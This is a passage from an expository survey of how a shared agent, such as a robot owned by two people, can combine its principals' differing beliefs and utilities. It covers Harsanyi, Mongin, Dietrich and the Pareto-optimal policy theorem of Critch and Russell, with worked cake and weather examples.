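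The second part is surprising because the condition involves only events that the principals agree about, yet it also constrains the agent's beliefs about events they dispute.

The proof uses a theorem of Lyapunov, which implies that for any two events, there is a third to which the agent and every principal each give a probability halfway between those they give the first two. The same holds for any other weighted average, with the same weights for everyone.

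1. If every principal gives an event probability 0.5, so does the agent. Take two outcomes that the agent does not value equally. One act yields the better outcome if the event occurs and the worse one if it doesn't, and another act does the reverse. Every principal is indifferent between these acts, so the agent must be too, which requires a probability of 0.5.
2. If two events have the same probabilities for every principal, they have the same probability for the agent. Suppose Alice gives both A and B a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives both 0.1, but the agent gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. The event "not B" has probability 0.1 for Alice, 0.9 for Bob and 0.4 for the agent. Some event lies halfway between A and "not B", so both principals give it 0.5 and the agent gives it 0.4. Step 1 rules this out.
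3. The agent's probability therefore depends only on the principals' probabilities. Lyapunov's theorem also implies that this dependence preserves mixtures, so it is a weighted sum, as in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. An event that is certain has probability 1 for everyone, so the weights add up to 1.
4. Finally, there are agreed events with any chances we like. They can replace the roulette wheel, and Harsanyi's theorem then gives the weighted sum of utilities.

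When Alice and Bob disagree about two events, their agreement about a ticket that depends on both can constrain the robot's beliefs about those events. Alice and Bob still give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Alice thinks the plant nursery will be open on Sunday with probability 0.7, and Bob with probability 0.3. If a roulette wheel lands in a marked third, the ticket pays if it rains. Otherwise, it pays if the nursery is closed. Alice's probability that the ticket pays is 0.9/3 + 2·0.3/3 = 0.5, and Bob's is 0.1/3 + 2·0.7/3 = 0.5. The robot must therefore also give the ticket a 0.5 probability of paying. This means it must give the nursery being open a probability of 0.5 if it gives rain 0.5, and 0.6 if it gives rain 0.7.

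The robot therefore cannot rely on Alice about the weather and Bob about the nursery, even if Bob walks past the nursery every day. With probabilities of 0.9 for rain and 0.3 for the nursery, it would give the ticket about 0.77. This inability is a serious limitation for an agent whose principals know about different things.

### Choosing the weights

The weights on beliefs need not match the weights on utilities. Alice and Bob might give Alice's forecasts four times the weight of Bob's but weight their utilities equally. On the free afternoon, the robot would give rain a probability of 0.74 and put up the shelves. If they also weighted their forecasts equally, the robot would give rain a probability of 0.5 and wash the car.

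The theorem alone allows negative weights and allows one principal to have all the weight. Gilboa and colleagues explain that stronger conditions, which Harsanyi and Mongin had already described, make all the weights positive. They hope the result will discourage a ruling party from using the impossibility theorems as an excuse to ignore minorities.

*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) goes further and derives particular weights. Restricted Pareto applies to one fixed set of principals, so it lets the weights change in any way when somebody's preferences change. Brandl instead looks for a single rule that covers every possible combination of beliefs and values in a group of at least three people.

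One of Brandl's axioms applies when a person is indifferent between all acts and society is indifferent between two particular acts. If the person comes to prefer one of those two, society must come to prefer it too, provided that the person's new beliefs and society's old ones agree on how likely each act is to lead to each outcome. Under a second axiom, society's ranking can depend on people's preferences only through the expected utility that each act gives each person. Brandl also requires that small changes in people's preferences never cause a jump in society's preferences, that the rule treats everyone alike, that nobody can impose their beliefs on society, and that society is indifferent if everyone is.

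Only one rule satisfies all six axioms. It averages the beliefs of everyone who is not completely indifferent, with equal weights, then rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds up the rescaled utilities. Under this rule, the seedlings and the car would each score 0.5 and the shelves 0.65, so the couple's robot would put up the shelves. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, mention Brandl's rule as similar to the result of Gilboa and colleagues, and refer to 2021 work by Billot and Qu in the same context.

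### When agreement reflects missing information

People can agree on a probability that none of them would accept after hearing what the others know. Mongin and Pivato (2019) call this *complementary ignorance* in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, and Mongin had earlier illustrated it with an urn example.

Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. E is the event that both balls are white or both are black. Alice gives E a probability of 0.1 if her ball is white, since Bob's would have to be white too, and 0.9 if hers is black. Bob reasons in the same way.

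| Alice's ball | Bob's ball | Chance of these draws | Alice's probability of E | Bob's probability of E | Equal average | Did E occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| White | Black | 9% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | No |
| Black | White | 9% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | No |
| Black | Black | 81% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |

Now suppose both have drawn white, and each privately tells the robot that E has a probability of 0.1. The robot knows how the game works, so it can infer both draws and be certain that E occurred. But E is an agreed event, so restricted Pareto requires the robot to assign it a probability of 0.1. Changing the weights would make no difference, because any weighted average of 0.1 and 0.1 is 0.1.

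This example also led Mongin to reject his own remedy for spurious unanimity, which was to follow people who rank the relevant events and outcomes in the same order. If Alice and Bob both prefer live seedlings to dead ones, we can set the utility of live seedlings to 1 and of dead ones to 0. The expected utility of a bet that yields live seedlings if E occurs is then the probability of E. Both owners rank the events and outcomes in the same order, and both would rather bet against E than on it. An agent that maximises expected utility and follows them must therefore also consider E less likely than not.

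The problem arises because Alice and Bob report to the robot without talking to each other. If each heard the other's 0.1, each would realise that the other had drawn white and would become certain. The robot could then safely adopt their shared belief. One exchange may not always be enough, and Mongin conjectures that for any fixed number of exchanges, some example needs more. Critch and Russell's assumption that the principals have already compared their beliefs avoids most of the difficulty. A designer who doesn't make that assumption could have the shared agent pass each principal's estimate to the others before averaging.

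Pivato and Tchouante add that an agent able to apply restricted Pareto has little excuse for overlooking the private information, because it must know the principals' probabilities in detail to find the agreed events. In the urn example, Alice would assign zero probability to every state in which her ball is black, so the robot could tell what she had drawn. They also point out that the agreed events change as people learn, and so do the comparisons that restricted Pareto covers.

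### Averaging before and after new evidence

Even when everyone has the same evidence, linear averaging causes problems once more evidence arrives. Suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9, Bob gives it 0.1, and the robot weights them equally. Then the barometer falls. All three think a fall is four times as likely if it is going to rain as if it is not.

Bayes' rule for learning from evidence is simple when stated in odds, the ratio of the probability that an event occurs to the probability that it does not. Evidence that is four times as likely if it rains as if it doesn't multiplies the odds of rain by four. Alice's odds rise from 9:1 to 36:1, a probability of about 0.97. Bob's rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 0.31.

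If the robot averages its owners' probabilities before the barometer falls, it starts at 0.5. The fall then raises its odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80. If it instead waits for its owners to update and averages their new probabilities, it gets 0.64.

A robot that keeps averaging its owners' current beliefs with fixed weights can't stick to its plans. Suppose planting is worth 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and another task is worth 7 whatever the weather. Before reading the barometer, the robot values planting at 8 if the barometer falls, so it pays 0.5 to reserve planting for that case. When the barometer does fall, the robot averages the owners' updated beliefs, values planting at 6.4, and pays another 0.5 to switch to the other task, which it could have had for nothing at the start.

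Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, uses a variant of the duel to show that a society's verdict can depend on whether it averages beliefs before or after updating them. The second man does not mind dying and may have a superior weapon, but both men then learn that he has no such weapon. If the society updates its own average belief, it comes to favour the duel, which has an expected utility of about 0.08. If it averages the men's updated beliefs instead, the expected utility is about −0.19 and it remains opposed. Dietrich notes that people could manipulate such a society by delaying information.

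### Geometric averages

The two orders give the same answer if the robot uses a *geometric average*. It raises each principal's probability for a state to the power of that principal's weight and multiplies the results:

p₀(s) = C·p₁(s)^v₁ × … × pₙ(s)^vₙ.

The weights again sum to 1, and the constant C makes the state probabilities sum to 1. With two equally weighted principals, the probability of each state is the square root of the product of their two probabilities, rescaled by C.

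Before the barometer falls, the geometric average of the owners' probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.3 for rain and also 0.3 for dry weather, so the robot gives rain a probability of 0.5. Updating on the barometer's fall raises this to 0.80. If the owners update first, their odds of rain become 36 to 1 and 4 to 9. The geometric average of these odds is 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80 again. The results match because evidence multiplies every principal's odds by the same factor and, since the weights add up to 1, multiplies the average odds by that factor too.

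Dietrich proved that, under some mild conditions, geometric averaging is the only way to get this agreement. He holds the principals' utilities fixed and considers rules that turn any beliefs the principals might have into preferences for the agent, as long as there is at least one state that nobody has ruled out. He imposes three requirements.

- When everyone learns that some event is true, the agent's new preferences are its old ones conditional on that event.
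- If all the principals have the same probabilities for every event, the agent respects Pareto indifference. Dietrich calls this *Minimal Pareto*.
- Small changes in the principals' preferences don't make the agent's preferences jump.

With three or more states, a rule satisfies all three requirements if and only if the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities and its probability function is a geometric average of the principals' probability functions. With two states, linear averages of beliefs also qualify. If the principals' utilities can vary too, the weights may depend on those utilities but not on anyone's beliefs.

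Minimal Pareto is weaker than restricted Pareto because it does not bind the agent to an agreement about one event when that agreement rests on disagreement about others. In Dietrich's example, everyone believes that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some believe this because they think government advisers have predicted harm and are right, others because they think the advisers have denied any harm and are wrong. The ticket on rain and the nursery is similar, since Alice and Bob reach 0.5 from opposite estimates of both events.

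Dietrich also shows that if every principal's beliefs have positive weight, geometric averaging works when only one principal learns something, which is why it solves the urn example. After both have drawn white, Alice and Bob each give 0.1 to two white balls and 0.9 to only their own ball being white. Two white balls is the only state that neither has ruled out, so after rescaling the robot gives it a probability of 1. The robot has to describe the possible draws separately, because if it distinguished only E from its opposite, it would still give E a probability of 0.1.

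This power to rule out states can do harm. If Bob stubbornly gives rain a probability of zero, the geometric average is zero for any positive weight on his beliefs, no matter how confident Alice is. A linear average with equal weights would still give rain 0.45. Bob's probabilities alone are not enough to tell whether he has evidence or is merely dogmatic, so the robot needs some other way to find out.

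Geometric averages also depend on how finely the agent divides the states. Suppose the robot starts to distinguish light rain from heavy rain, and its owners have the following beliefs.

| | Light rain | Heavy rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Bob | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Geometric average | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.625 |

Alice still gives rain 0.9 in total and Bob still gives it 0.1, but the robot's probability of rain has dropped from 0.5 to 0.375. The linear average would have stayed at 0.5. Dietrich accepts that this favours linear averages when building a group agent in practice. He replies that an ideal agent would use the most detailed description, and that people who become aware of new distinctions usually revise their old beliefs too, so linear averages would also change. That reply does not cover this case, where neither owner's probability of rain has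 changed.

### Whether the order should matter

Dietrich conjectures that only a rule that always adopts one principal's beliefs can meet both his requirements and restricted Pareto. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, would give up the requirement that averaging beliefs and updating them on evidence give the same result in either order, because we also learn from the evidence which principals predicted it.

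Yang imagines two experts on a disease. One assigns probability 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a mild outbreak. The other is certain of a severe outbreak. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so the first becomes certain that it is mild and the second remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these new opinions, and trusts the experts equally, has no reason to favour either. But someone who heard their earlier opinions knows that the first expert thought an outbreak unlikely, and should trust that expert less. A linear average of the earlier opinions, updated on the outbreak, assigns a probability of about 0.91 to a severe outbreak.

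Yang proposes replacing the full requirement with a weaker one, under which the order should not matter if the experts already agreed on the probability of every state that the evidence rules out. In that case they also gave the evidence itself the same probability, so its arrival gives no reason to think one expert predicts better than another. The weaker requirement leads to linear averages when combined with Savage's sure-thing principle (which makes the agent ignore states where two acts have the same outcome) and two conditions about respecting the experts' unanimous judgments. The full requirement, combined with the same two unanimity conditions, allows only rules that always adopt a single expert's belief.

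The barometer example fits Yang's diagnosis. Suppose the barometer falls with probability 0.8 before rain and 0.2 before dry weather. Alice expected it to fall with probability 0.74, and Bob with probability 0.26. If the robot averages their updated beliefs using these numbers as weights, it gets a 0.80 probability of rain, the same result as updating its own earlier average. An agent can therefore average its principals' beliefs linearly once and then follow Bayes' rule. Its belief remains a linear average of their current beliefs, so it still satisfies restricted Pareto. But the weights change, and the agent has to remember what each principal expected before the evidence arrived.

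### Separating values from forecasts

How to average beliefs is a question about how best to form them, while how to weight utilities is an ethical question. Pivato and Tchouante argue that there is no reason one theorem should answer both. An averaging method that suits a panel of independent experts may not suit people who have all read the same report, and in neither case does the method determine how much each person's interests should count.

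Mongin and Pivato separate the questions by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. In the robot's case, these could be the weather, which the owners disagree about, and a roulette wheel whose probabilities they agree on. If the agent maximises expected utility, obeys ex post Pareto, and follows unanimous preferences between acts when the weather is fixed and only the wheel is uncertain, then its utility is a weighted sum of the owners' utilities, and everyone uses the same probabilities for the wheel. The agent has its own probabilities for the weather, which need not be related to Alice's or Bob's. Mongin and Pivato prefer this solution to that of Gilboa and colleagues because it avoids both spurious unanimity and complementary ignorance.

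*Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (Pivato, 2022) instead requires the agent to respect only those unanimous preferences that remain stable in the long run. The principals disagree about the laws governing a random process and update their beliefs as it unfolds. This condition again makes the agent's utility a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, but its beliefs have to meet only a weak requirement of compatibility with theirs.

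Pivato and Tchouante use *almost-objective* events, to which people with very different beliefs give nearly the same probability. These events require neither a roulette wheel nor a long wait. Suppose x is the fraction of a rain gauge that tomorrow's rain will fill. Alice expects a lot of rain and has probability density 2x, while Bob expects little and has density 2(1 − x). They disagree strongly about the first decimal digit of x but much less about later ones.

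| Decimal digit of x | Alice's probability that it is 0 | Bob's probability that it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Second | 0.091 | 0.109 |
| Third | 0.0991 | 0.1009 |

A later digit divides the gauge into many tiny intervals. Alice's and Bob's densities hardly change within such an interval, so each of them assigns almost equal probabilities to its ten parts. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used this idea in 1912 to explain why people can agree on the chances of a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how it moves.

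An act that depends on a late enough digit can give any chosen outcomes almost any chances, and everyone will nearly agree on those chances. Pivato and Tchouante require that if all the principals keep preferring one such act to another as the digit gets later, the agent must not settle on the opposite preference. Provided there are two lotteries that all the principals rank in the same strict order, this requirement holds if and only if the agent's utility is a weighted sum of theirs with no negative weights. The result places no condition on the agent's beliefs. It also covers principals who have sets of beliefs and follow maxmin, because every probability in their sets approaches the same value as the digit gets later.

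A simpler version of restricted Pareto gives a similar result. It applies only to events on which the agent agrees with the principals, so it cannot force the agent to change its beliefs. But Pivato and Tchouante warn that it is still vulnerable to complementary ignorance, since the agent and the principals may all agree only because each lacks information the others have.

Two results restrict the agent's beliefs without restricting the weights on utilities. The first concerns acts that lead to one of two outcomes, which everyone, including the agent, ranks in the same order. If everyone maximises expected utility and the agent follows unanimous preferences between these acts, its probability function must be a linear average of the principals' with no negative weights. The second applies when each principal has a set of probability functions. A similar condition, such as the common-taste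 condition of Danan and colleagues, then restricts the agent to averages of probability functions from those sets.

Alice and Bob could therefore adopt the condition on utilities and decide separately whether to adopt the one on beliefs. Without the condition on beliefs, the robot can be certain of E in the urn example, but it can also ignore a sound forecast that they share. If they adopt the condition, the robot must follow every forecast they share, including the probability of 0.1 they both give E after drawing white.

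## Pareto-optimal policies and weights that follow predictive success

An agent that averages its principals' beliefs, or makes its own forecast, uses one probability function for everything it does. Critch and his co-authors instead leave Alice's and Bob's beliefs as they are and ask which policy the two would choose if they had to decide, before the agent starts work, how it will respond to anything it might observe. They prove that under such a policy, the agent evaluates each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs and, as observations come in, gives more weight to the principal who predicted them better.

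Critch published the result in 2017, and Critch and Russell restated it later that year. Desai, Critch and Russell added a small experiment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018).

### Acting on partial observations

All three papers describe the agent's task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each time step, the world is in a state that the agent can't see directly. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, whose probability depends on the state. It then acts, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the action. The process ends after a fixed number of steps.

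Each principal has his own POMDP, which contains his probabilities for the starting state, for how the world responds to actions, and for what the agent will observe in each state. It also contains his utility function, which can depend on the whole sequence of states. The principals only have to agree on the actions available to the agent, the observations it might receive and the number of steps, so that the same policy makes sense in everyone's model. They can even disagree about which states are possible.

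A policy gives the agent a probability for each action after every possible history of observations and past actions. Given a policy, Alice and Bob can each calculate its expected utility using their own model. In Savage's terms, a policy is an act, because it yields an outcome in each possible state of the world.

Critch and Russell call a policy *Pareto-optimal* if any policy that is better for one principal is worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs and utilities. Critch's first paper and the 2018 paper use a weaker definition, which requires only that no other policy be better for both principals. The ex ante Pareto principle is more demanding than either definition because it constrains how the agent ranks every pair of acts, not only which policy it adopts.

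The principals know each other's probabilities and have stopped revising them, so by Aumann's theorem they must have started from different priors. According to a commenter on a forum summary of Critch and Russell's paper, Critch once explained such disagreements differently, saying that people lack common knowledge of what their high-level words mean. That may well explain many real disagreements, but it fits less well in the model, where each principal knows exactly what the other believes.

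### Betting on a cake

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. The cake is either red (R) or green. Alice still assigns probability 0.9 to red, and Bob still assigns 0.1. Neither cares about the colour.

Splitting the cake is worth 20 each to Alice and Bob. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own beliefs, each expects 0.9·30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it to splitting. The policy is in effect a bet between them on the cake's colour.

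Critch and Russell compare this with a bet about trivia. If two people bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, the answer may not affect anything else either of them does, but because of the bet, whoever holds the money has to find out which year is correct.

In the other two papers, Alice and Bob agree about the cake but disagree about whether it will look red or green to the robot's sensors. The calculation is the same because the robot's policy can depend only on what it observes.

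Half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one, so splitting gives a total utility of 40, while the bet gives 30 whichever colour the cake turns out to be. The bet is attractive only because each expects to win it. Whether it really makes them better off is a separate question. If they disagreed less, with probabilities of red of 0.6 and 0.4, the bet would be worth 18 to each, so both would prefer the 20 they get from splitting. If the robot could cut the cake anywhere, they might still bet a thin slice.

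### Why fixed weights don't produce the bet

Suppose the robot looks at the cake, which removes all uncertainty, and then maximises r times Alice's expected utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's, where r is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Whatever colour the cake is, giving everything to Alice scores 30r, giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting scores 20.

| Alice's weight r | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
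|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Gives all to Bob or splits | At most 20 | At least 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Gives all to Alice or splits | At least 20 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

When r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot could use the colour to break a tie. With r at 1/3, for example, it could split a red cake and give Bob all of a green one. But no value of r makes giving everything to Alice and giving everything to Bob both best, so the robot can never carry out the bet. Whatever r is, at least one of them expects at most 20 rather than 27, and if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, both do.

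The trouble arises because the robot applies the weights after seeing the cake. If it instead compares whole policies before anyone has seen the cake, giving each principal a weight of 1 and adding up their expected utilities, the bet scores 27 + 27 = 54 and splitting scores 40, so it picks the bet. To follow this policy after seeing the cake, the robot has to act as though the weights had changed.

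### The theorem and its proof

Let w₁ and w₂ be the starting weights, which are not negative and add up to 1. Let h be a history, and let P₁(h) be the probability that Alice's model gives to the observations in h, taking the robot's actions as given. P₂(h) is the same for Bob. The theorem states that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the agent's choice after every history h maximises

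w₁·P₁(h)·E₁[u₁ | h, action] + w₂·P₂(h)·E₂[u₂ | h, action].

Here E₁[u₁ | h, action] is the utility Alice would expect if she had seen h and the agent took the action and then followed the policy. The starting weights are the same for every history, so all the change in weight comes from P₁(h) and P₂(h).

The proof has four steps.

1. *The achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set.* At the start, the agent can draw lots between two policies and stick to whichever it draws. Each principal's expected utility is then the corresponding average of his expected utilities for the two policies. So if we plot Alice's expected utility against Bob's for every policy, all the points on the straight line between any two achievable points are achievable too. With finitely many actions, observations and steps, the points fill a polygon. For the cake, there are nine policies that don't use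 lots (three divisions for each colour), and every other policy is a mixture of them.

2. *Every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum.* A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of the polygon. We can draw a straight line that touches the polygon at that point and leaves the rest of it on one side, and the slope of the line gives the ratio of the weights. Conversely, suppose a policy maximises a weighted sum with positive weights. If another policy were better for one principal and no worse for the other, its weighted sum would be higher, which is impossible.

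3. *The weighted sum is the value of a single problem.* Imagine that someone tosses a biased coin before the agent starts and hides the result. With probability w₁ the world follows Alice's model and the agent's payoff is Alice's utility. With probability w₂ the world follows Bob's model and the payoff is Bob's utility. The expected payoff of any policy is then w₁ times Alice's expected utility plus w₂ times Bob's, which is the sum from step 2. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore the best policies for an ordinary POMDP with one model and one utility function.

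4. *Bayes' rule changes the weights.* In a single POMDP, a policy is optimal if and only if each choice it makes is best given the history so far and the choices still to come. (This is Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, and it holds here for any utility function over sequences of states. After histories that have probability zero, the agent may do anything.) The agent doesn't see the coin, but what it observes is evidence about how the coin fell. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin chose Alice is now proportional to w₁·P₁(h), and the probability that it chose Bob is proportional to w₂·P₂(h). If we multiply each principal's remaining expected utility by these numbers, we get the formula in the theorem.

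The agent's own actions aren't evidence about the coin, because the policy chooses them the same way however the coin fell. The same proof works for any number of principals.

If a weight is zero, step 2 depends on the definition of Pareto optimality. Suppose Bob's weight is zero and there is some cake left that Alice can't eat. Throwing it away maximises the weighted sum just as well as giving it to Bob. The wasteful policy is still Pareto-optimal by the weaker definition, since no other policy would be better for Alice. It isn't Pareto-optimal by Critch and Russell's stricter definition, so their version of the theorem is correct only if both weights are positive.

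All three papers say that the mathematics is elementary. Part of the result was already known in another form, because Mongin had shown in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that a weighted sum of expected utilities satisfies the Pareto conditions. The three papers' related-work sections do not discuss his theorem. The papers add a description of how an agent that maximizes such a sum behaves over time.

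### Working out the weights

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. When the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the ratio becomes 9 to 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, giving Alice the whole cake scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 3, so the robot gives it all to Alice. If the cake is green, the ratio is 1 to 9 and the robot gives it all to Bob.

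The principals' probabilities don't have to mirror each other. In another of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If the Horsemen appear, weights that started equal become 0.9 for Alice and 0.2 for Bob, or 4.5 to 1 in Alice's favour. If they don't, the weights become 0.1 and 0.8, or 8 to 1 in Bob's favour.

The starting weights also matter. In the cake example there are five possibilities, apart from ties.

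| Alice's starting weight divided by Bob's | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/18 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/18 to 2/9 | Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/9 to 4.5 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 4.5 to 18 | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

No row in the table splits a cake of either colour, because both owners prefer the bet. They still have to bargain over which row to adopt, and Pareto optimality doesn't help them choose. Critch points out that a policy that ignores one principal entirely is Pareto-optimal, although no two nations would agree to it.

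Critch adds that the weights alone may not let the principals reach the bargain they want. Suppose Alice could expect 19 by getting her own robot. She would refuse the second row, which gives her only 18. Bob could offer her a mixture of the second and third rows, with a one in nine chance of the third, which would give her 19 and leave him about 28.8. The robot could choose such a mixture only if her weight is exactly 2/9 of his, and then it is indifferent among all of them, so the principals would also have to specify the mixture. Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly so that the edge of the polygon becomes a curve and each point on it has its own weights.

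Instead of bargaining, the owners could use a formula from work on people with shared beliefs. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) starts from Harsanyi's theorem and adds axioms that fix the weights, including one that the rule must not depend on which person holds which preferences. The resulting rule rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Depending on which of two axioms is relaxed, the scale covers either the available options or every option that could have been available. The options in the paper are lotteries with known probabilities, but Alice's and Bob's preferences between policies have the same mathematical form, because the robot can choose a policy by lot. Both owners' expected utilities run from 0 to 30 over the nine policies, so the formula gives them equal weights, and the robot settles the bet.

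### When beliefs agree

If Alice and Bob both give red a probability of 0.9, a red cake multiplies both weights by 0.9 and a green one multiplies both by 0.1, so the ratio of the weights stays the same. With equal weights, the robot splits the cake, because splitting it gives a total utility of 40 and giving it all to one person gives 30. In general, when the principals share all their beliefs, P₁(h) and P₂(h) are always equal, so the agent can drop them and maximise the expected value of a fixed weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

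The theorem departs from Harsanyi's rule by judging each option by each principal's own beliefs and by shifting the weights toward principals whose beliefs predict observations better. The first departure can occur without the second. On the robot's free afternoon, its owners disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow, but the robot has to choose a task today and observes nothing relevant beforehand. The weights therefore keep their initial values, but the robot still judges each task by each owner's own beliefs. With equal weights of 1, it washes the car, which is worth 18 in total, against 9 for either of the other tasks.

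### A coin that nobody tossed

The coin is imaginary, a device for calculating which policy both principals would have wanted at the start. After a red cake, the robot puts 90% on "Alice's model is right, and her utility is the one to maximise". This change in the weights looks like learning, but the cake's colour is not evidence that Alice deserves it more.

Suppose the robot instead averaged its owners' beliefs and then updated the average. It would also come to rely more on the forecasts of whoever predicted well. But it would keep its weights on their utilities separate, so with equal weights it would split the cake whatever the cake's colour. A Pareto-optimal policy uses the same weight for an owner's beliefs and her utility. Desai and colleagues remark that this is a little counterintuitive, because the better forecaster gets more of what she wants as well as more trust in her forecasts.

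A dogmatic principal also has less power than he would under geometric averaging. If Bob gives rain a probability of zero, his certainty does not affect how the robot judges Alice's interests, and he loses all his weight if it rains.

Critch offers a second, more speculative reading, in which the agent takes the coin seriously and so believes that the facts of the world reveal which values are correct. Many philosophers would say this confuses "is" with "ought", but people often feel that moral questions have right answers that experience can help them find. Critch suggests that if someone roughly followed a Pareto-optimal policy for several outlooks in her own mind, a change of weight between them might feel like discovering such an answer. He gives no evidence that people work this way, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

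Critch and Russell argue that a Pareto-optimal contract between parties with different beliefs will tend to settle bets between them, even if no clause mentions one. They think making the bets explicit could lead to contracts that both sides find more attractive, as long as both keep to them afterwards. They hope for the same effect with shared machines, such as an office assistant that a whole team controls or a security system that several companies or countries share.

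### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

With positive weights, the agent satisfies every version of ex ante Pareto. This is compatible with Mongin's impossibility theorem because the theorem assumes state-independent utility, and this agent's utility function depends on the state.

To see this, let s be the colour of the cake and x a way of dividing it. The robot chooses the division that maximises

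w₁·p₁(s)·u₁(x) + w₂·p₂(s)·u₂(x).

With equal weights, we can describe the robot as giving red a probability of 0.5 and having the utility function 0.9·u₁ + 0.1·u₂ if the cake is red and 0.1·u₁ + 0.9·u₂ if it is green. It values "all the cake to Alice" at 27 if the cake is red and 3 if it is green, although Alice enjoys it equally in both cases.

A robot whose utility function ignored the colour could not make the same choices without going against its owners in some other choice. Suppose it thinks both colours possible and chooses the bet. Since it gives everything to Alice for one colour and everything to Bob for the other, it must value these two outcomes equally, and at least as highly as splitting. So it considers a fair coin toss for the whole cake at least as good as splitting. But the coin toss is worth only 15 to each owner, and both would rather split.

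Economists who study insurance need state-dependent utility, because money may be worth more or less to people depending on whether they are alive, ill or well. Since the idea has this independent use, Mongin asked in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* whether it offers a good way out of his impossibility theorem.

Letting utility vary by state seems at first to avoid dictatorship. If the principals' and the agent's preferences between acts only have to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, utility can differ between states. Mongin shows that Pareto indifference then holds if and only if the agent's preferences come from a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities. Under strong Pareto, all the weights can be positive, so no principal has to be a dictator.

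However, the agent no longer has definite beliefs. We described the robot as giving red a probability of 0.5, but we could equally well say 0.8. Its utility for "all to Alice" if the cake is red would then be 16.875 instead of 27, which keeps the product of probability and utility the same (0.8·16.875 = 0.5·27). If we adjust its other utilities in the same way, the robot behaves identically in every situation. We could do this with any probability between 0 and 1. Mongin therefore notes that avoiding the paradox this way also means giving up Bayesianism.

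### Pinning the probabilities down

Mongin then tried a less permissive theory, which Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983. It lets utility depend on the state but adds a way to find out what a person believes. We ask the person to rank acts as he would if he gave the states probabilities that we specify. We can infer his utility in each state from this ranking, and then infer his actual probabilities by comparing it with his actual preferences. The method assumes that his preferences within any one state are the same in both rankings. Mongin notes that someone might find the question meaningless, since it asks what he would prefer if he held beliefs that are not his own.

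In the cake example, this brings the conflict back. If everyone imagines that red has a probability of 0.5, the bet is worth 15 to each owner and splitting is worth 20, so both want to split. But if the robot keeps its utilities of 0.9·u₁ + 0.1·u₂ for a red cake and 0.1·u₁ + 0.9·u₂ for a green one, it values the bet at 27 and splitting at 20. It therefore prefers the bet against both owners' wishes, although it followed their wishes in the real situation.

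A designer could have the robot recalculate its weights when its owners' beliefs change. If both gave red a probability of 0.5, the weights would stay equal and the robot would split the cake, as they wish and as the theorem requires. But the robot's ranking of the ways to divide a red cake would then depend on what its owners had predicted, which violates the assumption behind the method. The robot can respect unanimity in both situations only if what it treats as values already includes its owners' forecasts.

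Mongin's general results are narrower than his original theorem because they apply to particular states or groups of states. He assumes that the agent satisfies Pareto indifference in both the real and the imagined situation. If the principals' utility functions are affinely independent in every state of some group, the agent's relative probabilities for those states must match one principal's. Similarly, if the principals' probabilities for the group are independent, and nobody's preferences vary from one of those states to another, the agent must adopt one principal's values there, or the reverse of them. With only two principals, no independence assumption is necessary. For each state, either the agent's probability matches one principal's, or all three have the same utilities apart from the choice of zero, unit and sign.

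For larger groups, Mongin admits that the independence condition may hold in some states and fail in others. In one of his examples, two people are on holiday. In good weather, one cares whether they go climbing or canoeing, and the other cares whether they have a picnic or a swim. In bad weather, neither cares about either choice, so the condition fails. He also constructs a case with three principals and three states in which the agent gives each state a probability of one third, although no principal does, and the agent's utilities also differ from every principal's.

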